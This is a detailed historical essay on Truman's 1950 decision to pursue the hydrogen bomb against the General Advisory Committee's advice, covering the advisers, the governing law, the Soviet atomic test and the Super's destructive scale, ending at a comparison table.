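# Truman's hydrogen bomb decision and the Atomic Energy Commission advisers he overruled

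## What was the hydrogen bomb proposal, and who had the right to decide on it?

On 31 January 1950 President Harry Truman announced that he had told the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran American nuclear work, to continue work on all kinds of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. Three months earlier the Commission's General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had recommended against an all-out effort to build it. Oppenheimer had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that developed the first atomic bombs. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and Truman overruled the committee. In 1954 Oppenheimer lost his security clearance after a hearing in which the committee's advice counted against him.

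The episode is a well-documented override, meaning that the responsible official acted against formal expert advice. It also bears on what an expert body advising a government artificial intelligence project could achieve if it urged restraint on a government that believed it was in a race.

### Two kinds of bomb

An atomic bomb of the Hiroshima kind, or fission bomb, gets its energy from splitting heavy nuclei. When a neutron strikes a suitable nucleus of uranium or plutonium, the nucleus can split and release energy and more neutrons. *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history (Hewlett and Duncan, 1969), gives the average as slightly more than two new neutrons per split, based on the physics of the time. Those neutrons can split more nuclei, and if this chain reaction grows fast enough, the material explodes. The Hiroshima bomb released about 13 kilotons, the energy of 13,000 tons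 of TNT. The supply of uranium and plutonium limited how many bombs could be built. In 1947 the known stocks of uranium ore seemed barely enough to sustain production of a modest number of weapons.

In fusion, the reverse of fission, light nuclei join into heavier ones and release energy. It powers the stars, as the physicist Hans Bethe proposed in the 1930s. The nuclei repel one another and join only at temperatures of many millions of degrees, which nobody could produce on earth before the fission bomb. The centre of an exploding fission bomb passes 100 million degrees, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hydrogen Bomb* (2014), so such a bomb offered a possible way to start fusion.

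Physicists called the proposed weapon the Super. A fission bomb would ignite its fuel, deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that occurs in nature. Tritium, a still heavier form, would be added because a mixture containing it ignites at a lower temperature, but it had to be made in nuclear reactors, in tiny amounts. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the scientists' debate, put the cost of deuterium at cents per gram, against hundreds of dollars for fissionable material. A larger explosion needed only more fuel, so the weapon had no inherent upper limit. In May 1945 Oppenheimer guessed at a yield of 10 to 100 megatons, a megaton being equivalent to a million tons of TNT.

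A more modest device, the boosted bomb, used a small amount of fusion fuel to make a fission bomb more efficient. The advisers supported it throughout, but readers can easily confuse it with the Super in accounts of who supported or opposed "thermonuclear" work. Nobody in 1949 knew how to build the Super, and the design that existed on paper at the time later failed.

### The Super before September 1949

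Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller, both émigré physicists, discussed the idea of a hydrogen bomb, later called the Super, at lunch early in 1942, before anyone had built a nuclear reactor. Teller's first rough equations suggested that the bomb might ignite the light elements in the earth's crust. Better calculations at a conference in Berkeley that summer removed that fear, and for a while the physicists wrongly thought the fission bomb so straightforward that they could put their main effort into fusion. By February 1944, they had found that deuterium would lose heat too quickly to ignite without tritium. Los Alamos was focused on the war, so it gave the Super low priority and left Teller to work on it with a small group.

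None of the Los Alamos scientists objected to the weapon on moral grounds at this stage. Oppenheimer wrote to Washington in September 1944 that the subject should be pursued after the war "with vigor and diligence, and promptly". In June 1945, as a scientific panel for the secretary of war, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence put thermonuclear weapons first among the military developments they recommended.

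The bombing of Hiroshima changed the panel members' minds for a time, and in late September 1945 they advised against building the Super. Compton explained that "we should prefer defeat in war to a victory" won through the human disaster that its determined use would cause. Teller called moral opposition a fallacy and argued that Americans could delay such a bomb by some years at most. Norris Bradbury, who succeeded Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, held that the laboratory had to find out whether the bomb was feasible, much as doctors study cancer without wanting anyone to have it, though he did not expect to see a Super in his time.

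In April 1946 Los Alamos held a three-day conference on the hydrogen bomb. Its report, which Teller helped to write, concluded: "It is likely that a super-bomb can be constructed and will work." J. Carson Mark, a Los Alamos theorist, later judged the same evidence with much less confidence. In *A Short Account of Los Alamos Theoretical Work on Thermonuclear Weapons, 1946-1950*, Mark (1974) wrote that the studies had "merely sufficed to show that the problem was very difficult indeed". He drafted his account in 1954, when he knew how the design had turned out, and he wanted to correct what he thought was a false public impression of the laboratory's work. Still, his account explains the slow pace of the work better than the conference report does. The central question was whether the fuel would keep burning once lit, and the calculated energy gains and losses were about equal. Settling the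 question would take one of the largest calculations anyone had contemplated, with no guarantee of an answer.

Mark's staffing figures show how small the effort was. At the end of 1946 Los Alamos had eight theorists able to direct such work, and three of them worked mainly on fusion. By the end of 1949 it had 22 theorists, but they had a great deal of other work to do. About two of the roughly fifty experimental and engineering groups worked mainly on fusion. A serious program would also have needed more tritium than the reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, could make in a useful time, so it would probably have needed a new reactor. All of this would have drawn people and materials away from fission bombs, which were known to work. The country had about nine of them in 1946.

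The advisers' position shifted in these years. At the Committee's meeting in February 1947, Fermi, who had opposed the Super seventeen months earlier, urged work on it because the international situation was worsening. Oppenheimer at first suggested leaving the subject alone because so many of their colleagues disliked weapons work, then went along uneasily. The Committee agreed to give weapons priority and to speed up research, including research on fusion. But in March, on Oppenheimer's proposal, it assigned the Super a low priority. He thought nobody could settle the matter within five years, though a full analysis might come between 1952 and 1967. Fermi said at that meeting that the work needed a theorist of Teller's ability but "with a high degree of pessimism" about the prospects.

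In June 1948 the Committee recommended continuing work on the boosted bomb and making more tritium for it. James Conant, the president of Harvard, was uneasy even about this halfway step. Fermi answered that it was unwise "to remain in ignorance of the possibilities". According to Galison and Bernstein, no one on the Committee or the Commission asked for more because the scientists did not know how to make a Super and the armed forces had not said they wanted one. In late July 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, the Commission's chairman reported that theoretical studies were continuing "at a pace which does not interfere seriously with more urgent elements" of the Los Alamos program.

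Teller was the only leading figure whose view never changed. Oppenheimer, Conant and Fermi had each supported work on the Super at one time and had doubts or objections at another, so it is hard to see the advice of October 1949 as the automatic response of a group that had always opposed the bomb.

### What the law said

The scientists at the 1946 conference, even the enthusiasts, did not think the choice was theirs. Their report said that further decisions belonged to "the highest national policy". A few weeks earlier, Philip Morrison, a Los Alamos physicist who feared that technical momentum might carry the project forward, had written that the president and the secretary of state must make the decision to begin.

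The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which became law that August, created the Commission, whose five members the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. The Commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947. It owned all fissionable material in the country and every plant able to make enough for a bomb, and making an atomic weapon without its authority was a crime. The Act defined atomic energy broadly enough to cover fusion as well as fission, so no private company or university could have built a Super on its own.

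The president controlled the Commission's most important decisions. At least once a year he had to determine how much fissionable material it would produce. The Commission could conduct military research and manufacture bombs, but "such activities" required his express consent and direction, also at least once a year. The wording leaves some doubt about whether that condition applied to research or only to manufacture. Practice suggests it applied only to manufacture. In February 1947 the Commission decided on the next steps toward the Super without, as far as Galison and Bernstein could find, any word from Truman, who seems not to have known of the work before the autumn of 1949. A crash program, meaning an all-out effort at the highest priority, was different because it would have competed with the production program for reactors and materials, and the president set the size of that program.

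The law required the Commission to deal with two other bodies. One was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives. The Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", all atomic energy bills went through it, and it could summon witnesses and documents. It could order or forbid a weapon only by persuading Congress to pass a law. Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut, the Act's principal author, became its chairman in January 1949.

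The Military Liaison Committee represented the armed services, and the Commission had to consult it on anything the committee considered relevant to military uses. If committee members thought the Commission's action or inaction made it harder for the services to meet their responsibilities, they could complain to their civilian secretaries. Either secretary could then take the complaint to the president for a final decision.

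The General Advisory Committee had no right to bring a disagreement to the president, and the Commission did not have to take its advice. Its one task under the Act was to advise the Commission on "scientific and technical matters" in production, materials, and research and development. The president chose its nine members from civilian life, the members elected their own chairman, and they had to meet at least four times a year. The Act did not say how the Committee should work or choose its subjects, as Buckley, Conant and colleagues (1952) pointed out when they described their own job in *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee*.

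So the Committee could advise but lacked stop authority, the legal power to halt work. Its position had another weakness, which the Act's drafters probably never considered. The Committee would answer both whether the Super would work, which was clearly a scientific and technical matter, and whether the United States ought to want it, which was much less clearly one.

### Why the Committee's word carried weight

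The advisers had very little formal authority but a great deal of influence, mostly because the Commission was inexperienced. Its chairman, David Lilienthal, was a lawyer who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency, and he told the Senate that he had no scientific background worth mentioning. Only one of the first five commissioners, Robert Bacher, was a physicist, whereas every original member of the Committee had worked on the wartime bomb. At their first meetings, in January and February 1947, the Committee's members suggested candidates for director of research, considered the plans for new laboratories and settled priorities among weapons and reactors. McGeorge Bundy, who served two presidents as national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books that the commissioners had formal authority, but that the Committee's word on technical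 questions "had almost always been controlling".

Eight of the original nine were still members in the autumn of 1949:

- Oppenheimer had chaired the Committee from the start. In March 1947 the commissioners went through an FBI file that described his brother's Communist past and his wife's radical background, and he stayed in the post.
- Conant, a chemist, had been second in command of the government's wartime research office and was the member most consistently uneasy about the Super.
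- Fermi had built the first nuclear reactor. Isidor Rabi, like him a Nobel laureate in physics, had worked mainly on radar during the war. The two would write a separate opinion in October 1949.
- Glenn Seaborg, a chemist and a discoverer of plutonium, would miss the October meeting because he was in Europe.
- Lee DuBridge was a physicist and the president of the California Institute of Technology, Cyril Smith a metallurgist from wartime Los Alamos, and Hartley Rowe an engineer who had advised the laboratory.

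The ninth, Oliver Buckley of Bell Telephone Laboratories, had taken the seat of Hood Worthington, an engineer from the du Pont company.

### A stockpile that almost nobody could count

Any argument about whether the country needed a bigger bomb depended on how many bombs it already had. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* lists 50 weapons for 1948 and 170 for 1949. The 1949 weapons had a combined yield of 4.19 megatons, or about 25 kilotons each. Gartner's table of historical statistics, *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives a higher count of 235 for 1949. By the Department of Energy's official figures, a single Super at the bottom of Oppenheimer's 1945 range would have had more than twice the explosive energy of the whole arsenal. The arsenal was also growing quickly, and reached 299 weapons in 1950.

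Hardly anyone who would take part in the debate could have made that comparison. When the Committee asked for the stockpile figures in early 1947, Lilienthal would give them to its members only orally, and only to within 20 percent. Hewlett and Duncan describe the members closing their notebooks while Bacher recited the numbers. Congress had even less information. During Lilienthal's confirmation hearings, one senior senator had said he hoped the Joint Committee "would never know any of the atomic secrets", and the stockpile figures were largely kept from it. On 31 January 1949, exactly a year before Truman's announcement, McMahon, by then the Joint Committee's chairman, told an audience in Detroit that he did not know how many bombs the country had or how fast it was making them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). George Kennan, who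 headed policy planning at the State Department and would advise the secretary of state on the Super, never learned the number of bombs or asked for it.

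## How did the first Soviet atomic test lead to a call for a crash program?

On 23 August 1949 Teller listed subjects for Los Alamos's September weapons meeting and put the hydrogen bomb last. Galison and Bernstein conclude that even he had given up hope of a vigorous program. Six days later the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb at Semipalatinsk, in north-eastern Kazakhstan. By mid-October Teller was warning his colleagues that the United States' situation would be hopeless if the Soviets had a Super first.

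### How the Americans found out

The Soviet government did not announce the test. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified records on the episode, writes that it did not want to give the United States a new reason to speed up weapons work. It did not know that the US Air Force could detect a test from a distance.

The Air Force had that ability largely because of Lewis Strauss, a former banker and one of the Commission's five members. Soon after joining, he asked James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, whether anyone had arranged to detect a foreign atomic explosion. Nobody had, according to Friedman's *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*. The system that began operating in April 1949 was a stopgap that the government set up mostly to satisfy Strauss, according to the magazine *Cabinet* (2009).

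On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska caught radioactive debris on its filters. This was the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the first 111. The director of the Central Intelligence Agency reported the first signs on 9 September (Lynch, 2019, *How the U.S. Found Out About Russia's First Nuclear Test*). American and British planes collected more samples, and the Navy found fission products in rainwater. Analysts concluded from the debris that a plutonium bomb had exploded between 27 and 30 August. Vannevar Bush, who had directed the government's wartime research, headed a panel that reviewed the evidence and agreed. Oppenheimer sat on the panel, so he knew of the Soviet bomb before the public did.

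Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. The White House wanted to forestall any triumphant announcement from Moscow, according to the History News Network. In his *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949), he told Americans that the government had always taken the probability of a foreign bomb into account. He repeated his call for international control of atomic energy and did not mention any new American weapon.

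### Why an expected event came as a shock

Truman had some reason to be calm. At the end of the war, most American atomic scientists estimated that the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build a fission bomb. The first Soviet test came four years and six weeks after the first American one, as the physicist Herbert York pointed out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. York thought many officials had forgotten the estimate or never heard it, and that a Soviet bomb did not fit their picture of the Soviet Union as technologically backward.

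That explains only part of the surprise, because later estimates had put the date further off. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* (2009) states that informed scientific opinion had been that a Soviet bomb was years away. York describes a different forecast, which is why the two accounts seem to conflict. Friedman writes that by about 1947 Oppenheimer thought the Soviets were still a decade from success, and Naval Intelligence gave 1952 as the earliest date. Los Alamos also planned on 1952. The CIA's estimates in 1948 and 1949 gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, with mid-1950 as a remote possibility. Its analysts repeated the 1953 date in a paper of 20 September 1949, the same day Bush's panel reported to the Air Force on the explosion.

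Officials who relied on the latest intelligence had more reason to be surprised than those who remembered what the scientists had said in 1945. Burr blames the CIA's analysts, who treated atomic intelligence as marginal. They failed to consider CIA agents' reports that Germany was producing purified calcium, which the Soviets needed to make uranium metal. They also did not know how deeply Soviet spies had penetrated the wartime bomb project. That spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

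The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told the Joint Committee on 17 October that the estimate had been wrong by only "a few months". McMahon then read out the passage that gave the date as mid-1953. Senator Eugene Millikin called it a "very bad mis-estimate" and saw no assurance that the country would have an adequate intelligence organization in future.

Because American intelligence had misjudged the date of the Soviet atomic bomb by almost four years, nobody in the debate over the Super could say with confidence that the Soviets were not already working on a hydrogen bomb. John Manley, the associate director of Los Alamos, addressed this uncertainty in an open letter to the laboratory on 13 October. Americans knew so little about Soviet work, he wrote, that "we should no longer assume any time scale for their developments" and should move as fast as resources allowed. Manley felt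 this urgency even though he later opposed the Super.

Other events had already alarmed Washington. Communists had seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June the Soviet Union had begun a blockade of West Berlin that lasted almost a year. In China the Communist army took Peking early in 1949, and Mao Zedong proclaimed the People's Republic on 1 October, eight days after Truman's announcement. York wrote that the West generally saw the Communist countries as a single aggressive alliance with almost half the world's people. Many Americans had counted on the atomic monopoly to make up for those countries' larger armies, and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson held down military spending both before and after the Soviet test.

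James Webb, the under secretary of state, told the cabinet that "we are in a straight race with the Russians." Lilienthal, who later opposed the Super, wrote in his diary that talk of having anticipated everything and continuing the same program was "the bunk". On 6 October Air Force intelligence reported that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States and return home. But Burr notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons even at the end of 1951.

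### One proposal among several

The United States could expand its atomic effort without building the Super. The Commission later told Truman, in a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that it had been reviewing its entire program since the Soviet explosion. Most of the proposals it received extended work already under way. Officials wanted to find more raw material, produce more fission bombs and adapt them to more kinds of aircraft and targets. Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, proposed a six-day week and more staff, especially theoretical physicists. He also wanted faster work on ordinary fission bombs and on the boosted bomb, which the laboratory had already scheduled for a test in 1951.

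On 29 September the Joint Committee had a list of 23 possible ways to improve the country's nuclear weapons, including an all-out effort on the Super.

In a secret report to Lilienthal on 26 September, Oppenheimer wrote that the real impact of the Soviet test lay "in the response of public opinion and public policy to the fact". The members of the General Advisory Committee doubted that they could foresee that response, so they put off any new recommendations. Oppenheimer expected the committee to take up the matter at its next meeting in early December. The reason for waiting was sensible, but the delay let people who already knew what they wanted act first.

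### The campaign for the Super

On 5 October, Strauss proposed a crash program in a memorandum to his fellow commissioners. He called for "a quantum jump in our planning" and "an intensive effort to get ahead with the super". He wrote that he was thinking of a commitment of talent and money comparable, if necessary, to the one that had produced the first atomic bomb.

The commission's chairman was likely to resist the memorandum, so Strauss also took it to McMahon and sent it to Sidney Souers, an old friend who was executive secretary of the National Security Council, the president's foreign and military policy staff. Souers passed it to Truman within days. Bundy wrote in The New York Review of Books that Truman, through Souers, encouraged Strauss to press for an early decision. Truman had therefore shown interest in the proposal before his government's scientific advisers met to consider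 it.

Strauss also asked the Commission to refer the proposal to the General Advisory Committee, presumably not expecting the committee to oppose it. Time's *The Atom* reports that he urged a special session.

In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), written on 25 November, Strauss said he believed his memorandum had started the debate. His claim was a good one, since Bundy found no earlier recorded recommendation. But the Joint Committee had listed the same idea a week before the memorandum, and a group of scientists at Berkeley reached it independently.

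The chemist Wendell Latimer had persuaded Ernest Lawrence, the director of Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory, that the Super was the right response. Luis Alvarez, a physicist at the laboratory, had come to the same view. Until then, Lawrence had paid little attention to the Super, and his advice on weapons had mostly concerned contaminating enemy territory with radioactive material. He had also served on the scientific panel that advised against the Super in September 1945. Now he was one of the Super's strongest advocates, and he had a Nobel Prize and many friends in Washington.

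On 7 October Lawrence and Alvarez met Teller and others at Los Alamos. Alvarez wrote in his diary that the scientists there gave the project a "good chance if there is plenty of tritium available". Existing reactors could not supply that much, so Lawrence and Alvarez decided to promote a new heavy-water reactor along with the bomb.

Lawrence and Alvarez had lunch with McMahon in Washington on 10 October. A memorandum in the Joint Committee's files records their "grave concern" that the Soviet Union was giving the Super top priority. Their reasons were that the Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza was a leading authority on the light elements, and that the Soviets, who would struggle to match the Americans in ordinary atomic bombs, had every incentive to get the Super first. These points made a Soviet program plausible but were not evidence that one existed. Still, the two men told McMahon that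 for the first time they feared America might lose a war.

A week later McMahon, the chairman of the Joint Committee, repeated the scientists' inference in a letter to the Commission. He wrote that there was "reason to fear" that the Soviet Union had given top priority to a thermonuclear bomb, and that if it succeeded first, "the fatal consequences are obvious." He wanted an American effort as bold and urgent as the wartime atomic project.

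William Borden, executive director of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, was another early advocate, according to York. The committee later reported that McMahon also told the staff that autumn to study the hydrogen bomb in relation to international control. Borden's staff compiled a chronology of the program, which Galison and Bernstein rely on for their account of the lunch.

Historians' accounts of the rest of the tour rely heavily on Alvarez's testimony at Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing. He testified that Lilienthal was the only commissioner who resisted, turning his chair to look out of the window. He said Rabi was "happy at our plans" and told the Berkeley physicists it was time they got back to work. DuBridge raised no objection. Back in California, Alvarez counted Seaborg and the theorist Robert Serber among the supporters.

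Alvarez probably took too much encouragement from these conversations. He and Lawrence were promoting a reactor as well as a bomb, and a reactor had many other uses. Serber wanted the reactor but thought the Super as then conceived would never work. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, he recalled that he and Oppenheimer "didn't disagree at all about Teller and the Super" and that a crash program made no sense at that point.

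Teller, meanwhile, lobbied Los Alamos. In an open letter on 13 October, he wrote that Soviet progress seemed at least as fast as American progress. He said the laboratory must either develop the Super as soon as possible or establish with some certainty that nobody could build it. The second option was harder to reject, since even a sceptic might want to know whether the weapon was possible.

Teller also travelled to Ithaca, New York, to recruit Bethe, who had led the theorists at wartime Los Alamos, and he told Alvarez that they could count on Bethe. Bethe was tempted, but then he talked at length with the physicist Victor Weisskopf about what a war with hydrogen bombs would be like. They agreed that even if the United States won, the world afterwards would not be one they wanted to preserve, and Bethe decided not to join.

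### What Oppenheimer thought, and what the Commission asked

On 21 October Oppenheimer described the campaign in a letter to Conant. He called Lawrence and Teller "promoters" and complained that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had joined McMahon's committee in treating the Super as the answer to the Soviet bomb. He was not sure that "the miserable thing" would work, or that anyone could deliver it to a target except by "ox cart".

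Yet the Committee's chairman did not propose to stop the research. "It would be folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon," he wrote a week before the Committee met. He objected more to the claims people were making for the bomb, and he worried that the country might become committed to it "as the way to save the country and the peace". He thought American war plans already relied too much on nuclear weapons and that the Super would make this worse.

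Conant may already have taken a harder line. Teller testified in 1954 that Conant had written to Oppenheimer that the Super would be built only "over my dead body", and Galison and Bernstein date the letter to early October. But the historian Richard Rhodes, who interviewed Serber for the Nuclear Museum's collection, said no one had ever found it, and noted that Oppenheimer did not mention Conant's position in his own letter of 21 October. Serber did remember Oppenheimer showing him what Conant had proposed, so Conant probably made his view known in some form before the meeting.

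By then the Committee could no longer wait until December. Lilienthal had written to Oppenheimer on 11 October, six days after Strauss's memorandum, and the Commission called a special meeting for the end of the month. Without the Soviet test, the Committee would probably not have received such a request. In a 1954 letter quoted by Time, Oppenheimer likewise wrote that "no serious controversy arose about the Super" before the Soviet explosion.

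Sumner Pike, the Commission's acting chairman, sent the questions on 21 October, the day Oppenheimer wrote to Conant. The broadest was whether the Commission was doing what it ought to do for "the common defense and security". The others dealt with the Super and its alternatives:

- Should the Commission concentrate on building up the stockpile of fission bombs, or pursue the Super, which would compete with them for neutrons? (Reactors use neutrons to make both plutonium and tritium.)
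- How did the Super compare with making fission bombs smaller, lighter and easier to handle?
- Was it clear that the United States would use a Super if it had one?
- What would the weapon be worth militarily, if delivered? "Would it be worth 2, 5, 50 existing weapons?"
- What would it cost in scientific talent, facilities and money?

Physicists and engineers could answer some of these questions. But the president would have to decide whether the nation would use such a bomb, and the armed services would have to judge its military worth. Neither question was clearly part of the Committee's task under the Act, but the Commission had asked about both. Six members of the General Advisory Committee (1949) later put the request more simply. They understood the Commission to be asking whether to begin at once an "all-out" effort to develop a weapon that released 100 to 1,000 times as much energy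 as existing atomic bombs.

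## What did the advisers recommend, and how strong were their reasons?

In its report of 30 October 1949, the General Advisory Committee advised the Commission against an all-out effort to build the Super. All eight members present agreed. Six wanted the United States to commit itself unconditionally never to build the weapon, while Fermi and Rabi wanted it to renounce the Super and invite other countries to make the same pledge. The committee still supported other nuclear weapons work, and in the same report it asked for more fissionable material, more tactical weapons and work on the boosted bomb.

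The advisers made a good case that the Super would add little to American striking power over the next few years. Their case for restraint was much weaker, because they gave no reason to think the Soviet government would hold back too.

### How the members reached their view

Most of the members met on Friday, 28 October. Kennan briefed them on the Soviet Union, Bethe described the technical problems of the Super, and Serber argued for the reactor that Lawrence wanted.

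On Saturday morning the advisers questioned senior officers, with all five commissioners present. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the weapon's chief value was "psychological", according to Lilienthal's diary, which Galison and Bernstein quote. The officers were unsure whether the United States would launch an atomic attack if the Soviet Union invaded Western Europe and could retaliate by bombing London. The Commission had asked the Committee what a Super would be worth militarily, but the armed services had not settled which Soviet targets would need one or how many fission bombs they would give up to get it.

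The members still disagreed sharply that afternoon. Conant was flatly against the Super on moral grounds, and Smith and Rowe sided with him. "We built one Frankenstein," Rowe said. Lilienthal thought Oppenheimer leaned the same way. Buckley saw no moral difference between one weapon and another several times its size, and Conant answered that there were grades of morality. Rabi was "completely on [the] other side". He expected the government to go ahead and thought the only question was who would join in. Fermi thought the country had to explore and make the weapon, and could decide later whether to use it. By Sunday Fermi and Rabi had signed a statement calling the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

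Conant probably did more than anyone else to bring about the Committee's opposition to the Super. Lilienthal telephoned the next day to congratulate him, and believed that the Committee might well have favoured the weapon without him. Bethe, Rabi, DuBridge and the mathematician John von Neumann also remembered him as the leader of the opposition. Oppenheimer had written on 21 October that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon. In a 1957 interview he said he had changed his position because Conant "just wouldn't have this", and suggested that going along had been a mistake. The eight signers therefore did not all reach their judgments independently, although nobody has suggested that anyone signed against his will.

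Several of these men had earlier supported the Super. In October 1944 Fermi recommended that the government pursue it in peacetime. In May 1945 Conant urged "an all out research program" on it, along with an equally strong push for an international arms commission. That August, Oppenheimer's scientific panel called the Super's technical prospects "quite favorable" in a *Letter to Secretary of War Henry Stimson*.

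Galison and Bernstein criticise the members for never explaining how they moved from approving slow research, as they had since 1947, to opposing the program. This criticism does not apply to the advice all eight gave against a crash program. Nobody had proposed such a program before the Soviet test, and a person can oppose one while favouring slow research. But the six in the majority wrote that a Super "should never be produced", and they should have explained why they had approved steps toward it for almost three years.

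Seaborg, the absent ninth member, had written to Oppenheimer on 14 October that he deplored the prospect of a tremendous effort on the Super, but that he had "been unable to come to the conclusion that we should not." Long afterwards he told an interviewer that he had put this mildly because he hoped to persuade Oppenheimer. Some members may have seen the letter before the meeting, but Galison and Bernstein doubt that such a hesitant letter would have changed any votes. Oppenheimer's covering letter to Lilienthal mentioned Seaborg's absence but not his opinion, so anyone who read only the report would not have known that Seaborg leaned towards pursuing the Super.

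### More atomic bombs and a new reactor

In Part I of the report, the Committee said it was not satisfied that the country was producing as much fissionable material as it could or should. It wanted urgent studies of low-grade ores and new plants, and it told the Commission to estimate the cost of expensive projects before rejecting them. It also asked for more work on atomic weapons for tactical use, meaning against armies in the field rather than cities.

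York stressed these recommendations in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* because people had often suggested that Oppenheimer and Conant opposed nuclear weapons in general. Both men hoped that international agreement would eventually abolish nuclear weapons. Until then they wanted a larger and more varied arsenal, and the Super was the only type of nuclear weapon the Committee opposed.

The members also wanted the Commission to start promptly on reactors that would supply spare neutrons for making tritium and two fissionable materials, plutonium and uranium-233. The Committee strongly favoured using tritium in the boosted bomb if the tests planned for 1951 went well. All eight members hoped that nobody would need tritium for a Super, and the majority wanted the Commission's contractors to understand that the reactors were not a step toward one.

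A reactor that made tritium for boosted bombs could also make it for the Super. If the government had taken the Committee's advice and later changed its mind, it would already have had much of the equipment it needed. This made restraint less risky and would have been a good argument for the Committee's program, but the members did not use it.

### No proof without a full test

In Part II the Committee explained what building a Super would take. The Commission would need tritium for every bomb, and theorists would have to reduce "very great uncertainties" about how the weapon would behave. Engineers would then have to design it, and a test would have to show whether a fission bomb could ignite the mixture of deuterium and tritium.

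The members thought no experiment short of a full test would make anyone much more confident that a design would work. Theoretical studies were useful but could not settle the question. The Commission might need many tests to find a workable design, or to show beyond reasonable doubt that there was none. Even so, the Committee thought "an imaginative and concerted attack" had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

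Critics later accused the advisers, and Oppenheimer in particular, of understating the technical prospects to support a moral objection. The five-year estimate is strong evidence against that. York thought the estimate could hardly have been more positive, given what anyone knew in 1949. The commissioners accepted it in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), their 9 November memorandum to Truman, and added that development would probably take at least three years.

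Oppenheimer defended the estimate under oath at the 1954 hearing where the government used the report against him. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Classified Testimony of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (1954) records him telling the board that some scientists would have thought the estimate too cautious and others would have thought the weapon impossible. He testified that the objection was "that we did not like the weapon, not that it couldn't be made".

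The members also used the need for a full test in Part III, where they suggested that the government tell the public that nobody could explore the Super without developing and firing it. If that was right, there was little room for a compromise in which the country first found out whether the weapon was possible and then decided whether to build it. Teller had offered Los Alamos something close to that compromise two weeks earlier.

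But this cannot have changed Oppenheimer's mind, because he had already described the Super as "singularly proof against any form of experimental approach" in his letter of 21 October, when he still thought the country had to explore it.

The Committee also left unclear what should happen to the small theoretical effort at Los Alamos. York assumed that it would have continued, and he read the Committee's support for the boosted bomb as support for basic research on fusion. Galison and Bernstein read the majority's advice as a recommendation for no Super program at all. York's reading fits what the Committee wrote about fusion in general, but the six members of the majority wrote that the Commission should not undertake the Super program, which is closer to Galison and Bernstein's reading.

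### What all eight agreed on, and where they split

In Part III the members set out what they agreed on. They all hoped the world could avoid developing the weapon, and they were reluctant to see the United States take the initiative. They thought it "wrong at the present moment" to commit the country to an all-out effort. They also wanted the government to declassify enough for a public statement about the Super. The statement would describe the destruction the weapon could cause and mention deuterium, but leave out tritium and the method of ignition.

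They disagreed about how binding the American commitment should be, and attached two separate opinions.

Conant wrote the majority opinion, which Oppenheimer, DuBridge, Rowe, Smith and Buckley also signed. They argued that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage that could come from this development". A weapon with no upper limit on its explosive power might become "a weapon of genocide", and the fallout from even a few large ones might affect the whole world. They also argued that owning it would turn world opinion against the United States, and that if the Soviet Union built and used one, the United States could answer with its atomic bombs.

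Fermi and Rabi used harsher moral language but made a less absolute recommendation. They wanted the president to tell the world that starting such a program was wrong "on fundamental ethical principles" and to invite other nations to join "a solemn pledge" not to develop or build such weapons.

The two opinions differed most on what the United States should do if the Soviet Union refused to pledge not to build the Super. The majority would still have committed the United States to not building it. In Part III, the Committee described the minority's commitment as conditional on the Soviet response, and the commissioners explained it to Truman the same way. But Fermi and Rabi, the minority, did not write in their opinion that the United States should build the Super if the Soviets refused. They also did not explain why a refusal should change the answer, even though a program that was wrong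 on fundamental principles would presumably still be wrong.

### How much more would a Super destroy?

The six members of the majority described a weapon with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of existing bombs but only 20 to 100 times the area of damage. Area grows more slowly than energy because a blast spreads in three dimensions, while a city is more or less flat. The energy has to fill a volume, so the radius of destruction grows as the cube root of the energy. The area inside that radius grows as the square of the radius, and therefore as the energy to the power of two-thirds:

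area ratio = (energy ratio)^(2/3)

This gives about 21.5 times the area for 100 times the energy, and exactly 100 times the area for 1,000 times the energy. The majority gave the same figures but rounded the lower one. Fermi and Rabi put the area at 150 to about 1,000 square miles, which implies 7 to 10 square miles for an ordinary atomic bomb. A thousand square miles is roughly the land area of Rhode Island.

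One very large explosion is a wasteful way to use energy. A thousand separate fission bombs with the same total energy as the largest Super could destroy ten times the area. But energy from deuterium was cheap, so the military comparison depended on what each weapon would cost to build.

DuBridge worked this out in a letter to Lilienthal on 5 December. He reckoned that each Super would need as much fissionable material as four fission bombs. Making its tritium would take up reactor time that could have produced four more. A Super would therefore cost the country eight fission bombs. Combining his price with the two-thirds rule gives the following comparison:

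| Energy of the Super (fission bomb = 1) | Area destroyed (fission bomb = 1) | Area destroyed, compared with eight fission bombs |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 8 | Equal |
| 100 | 21.5 | 2.7 times |
| 1,000 | 100 | 12.5 times |

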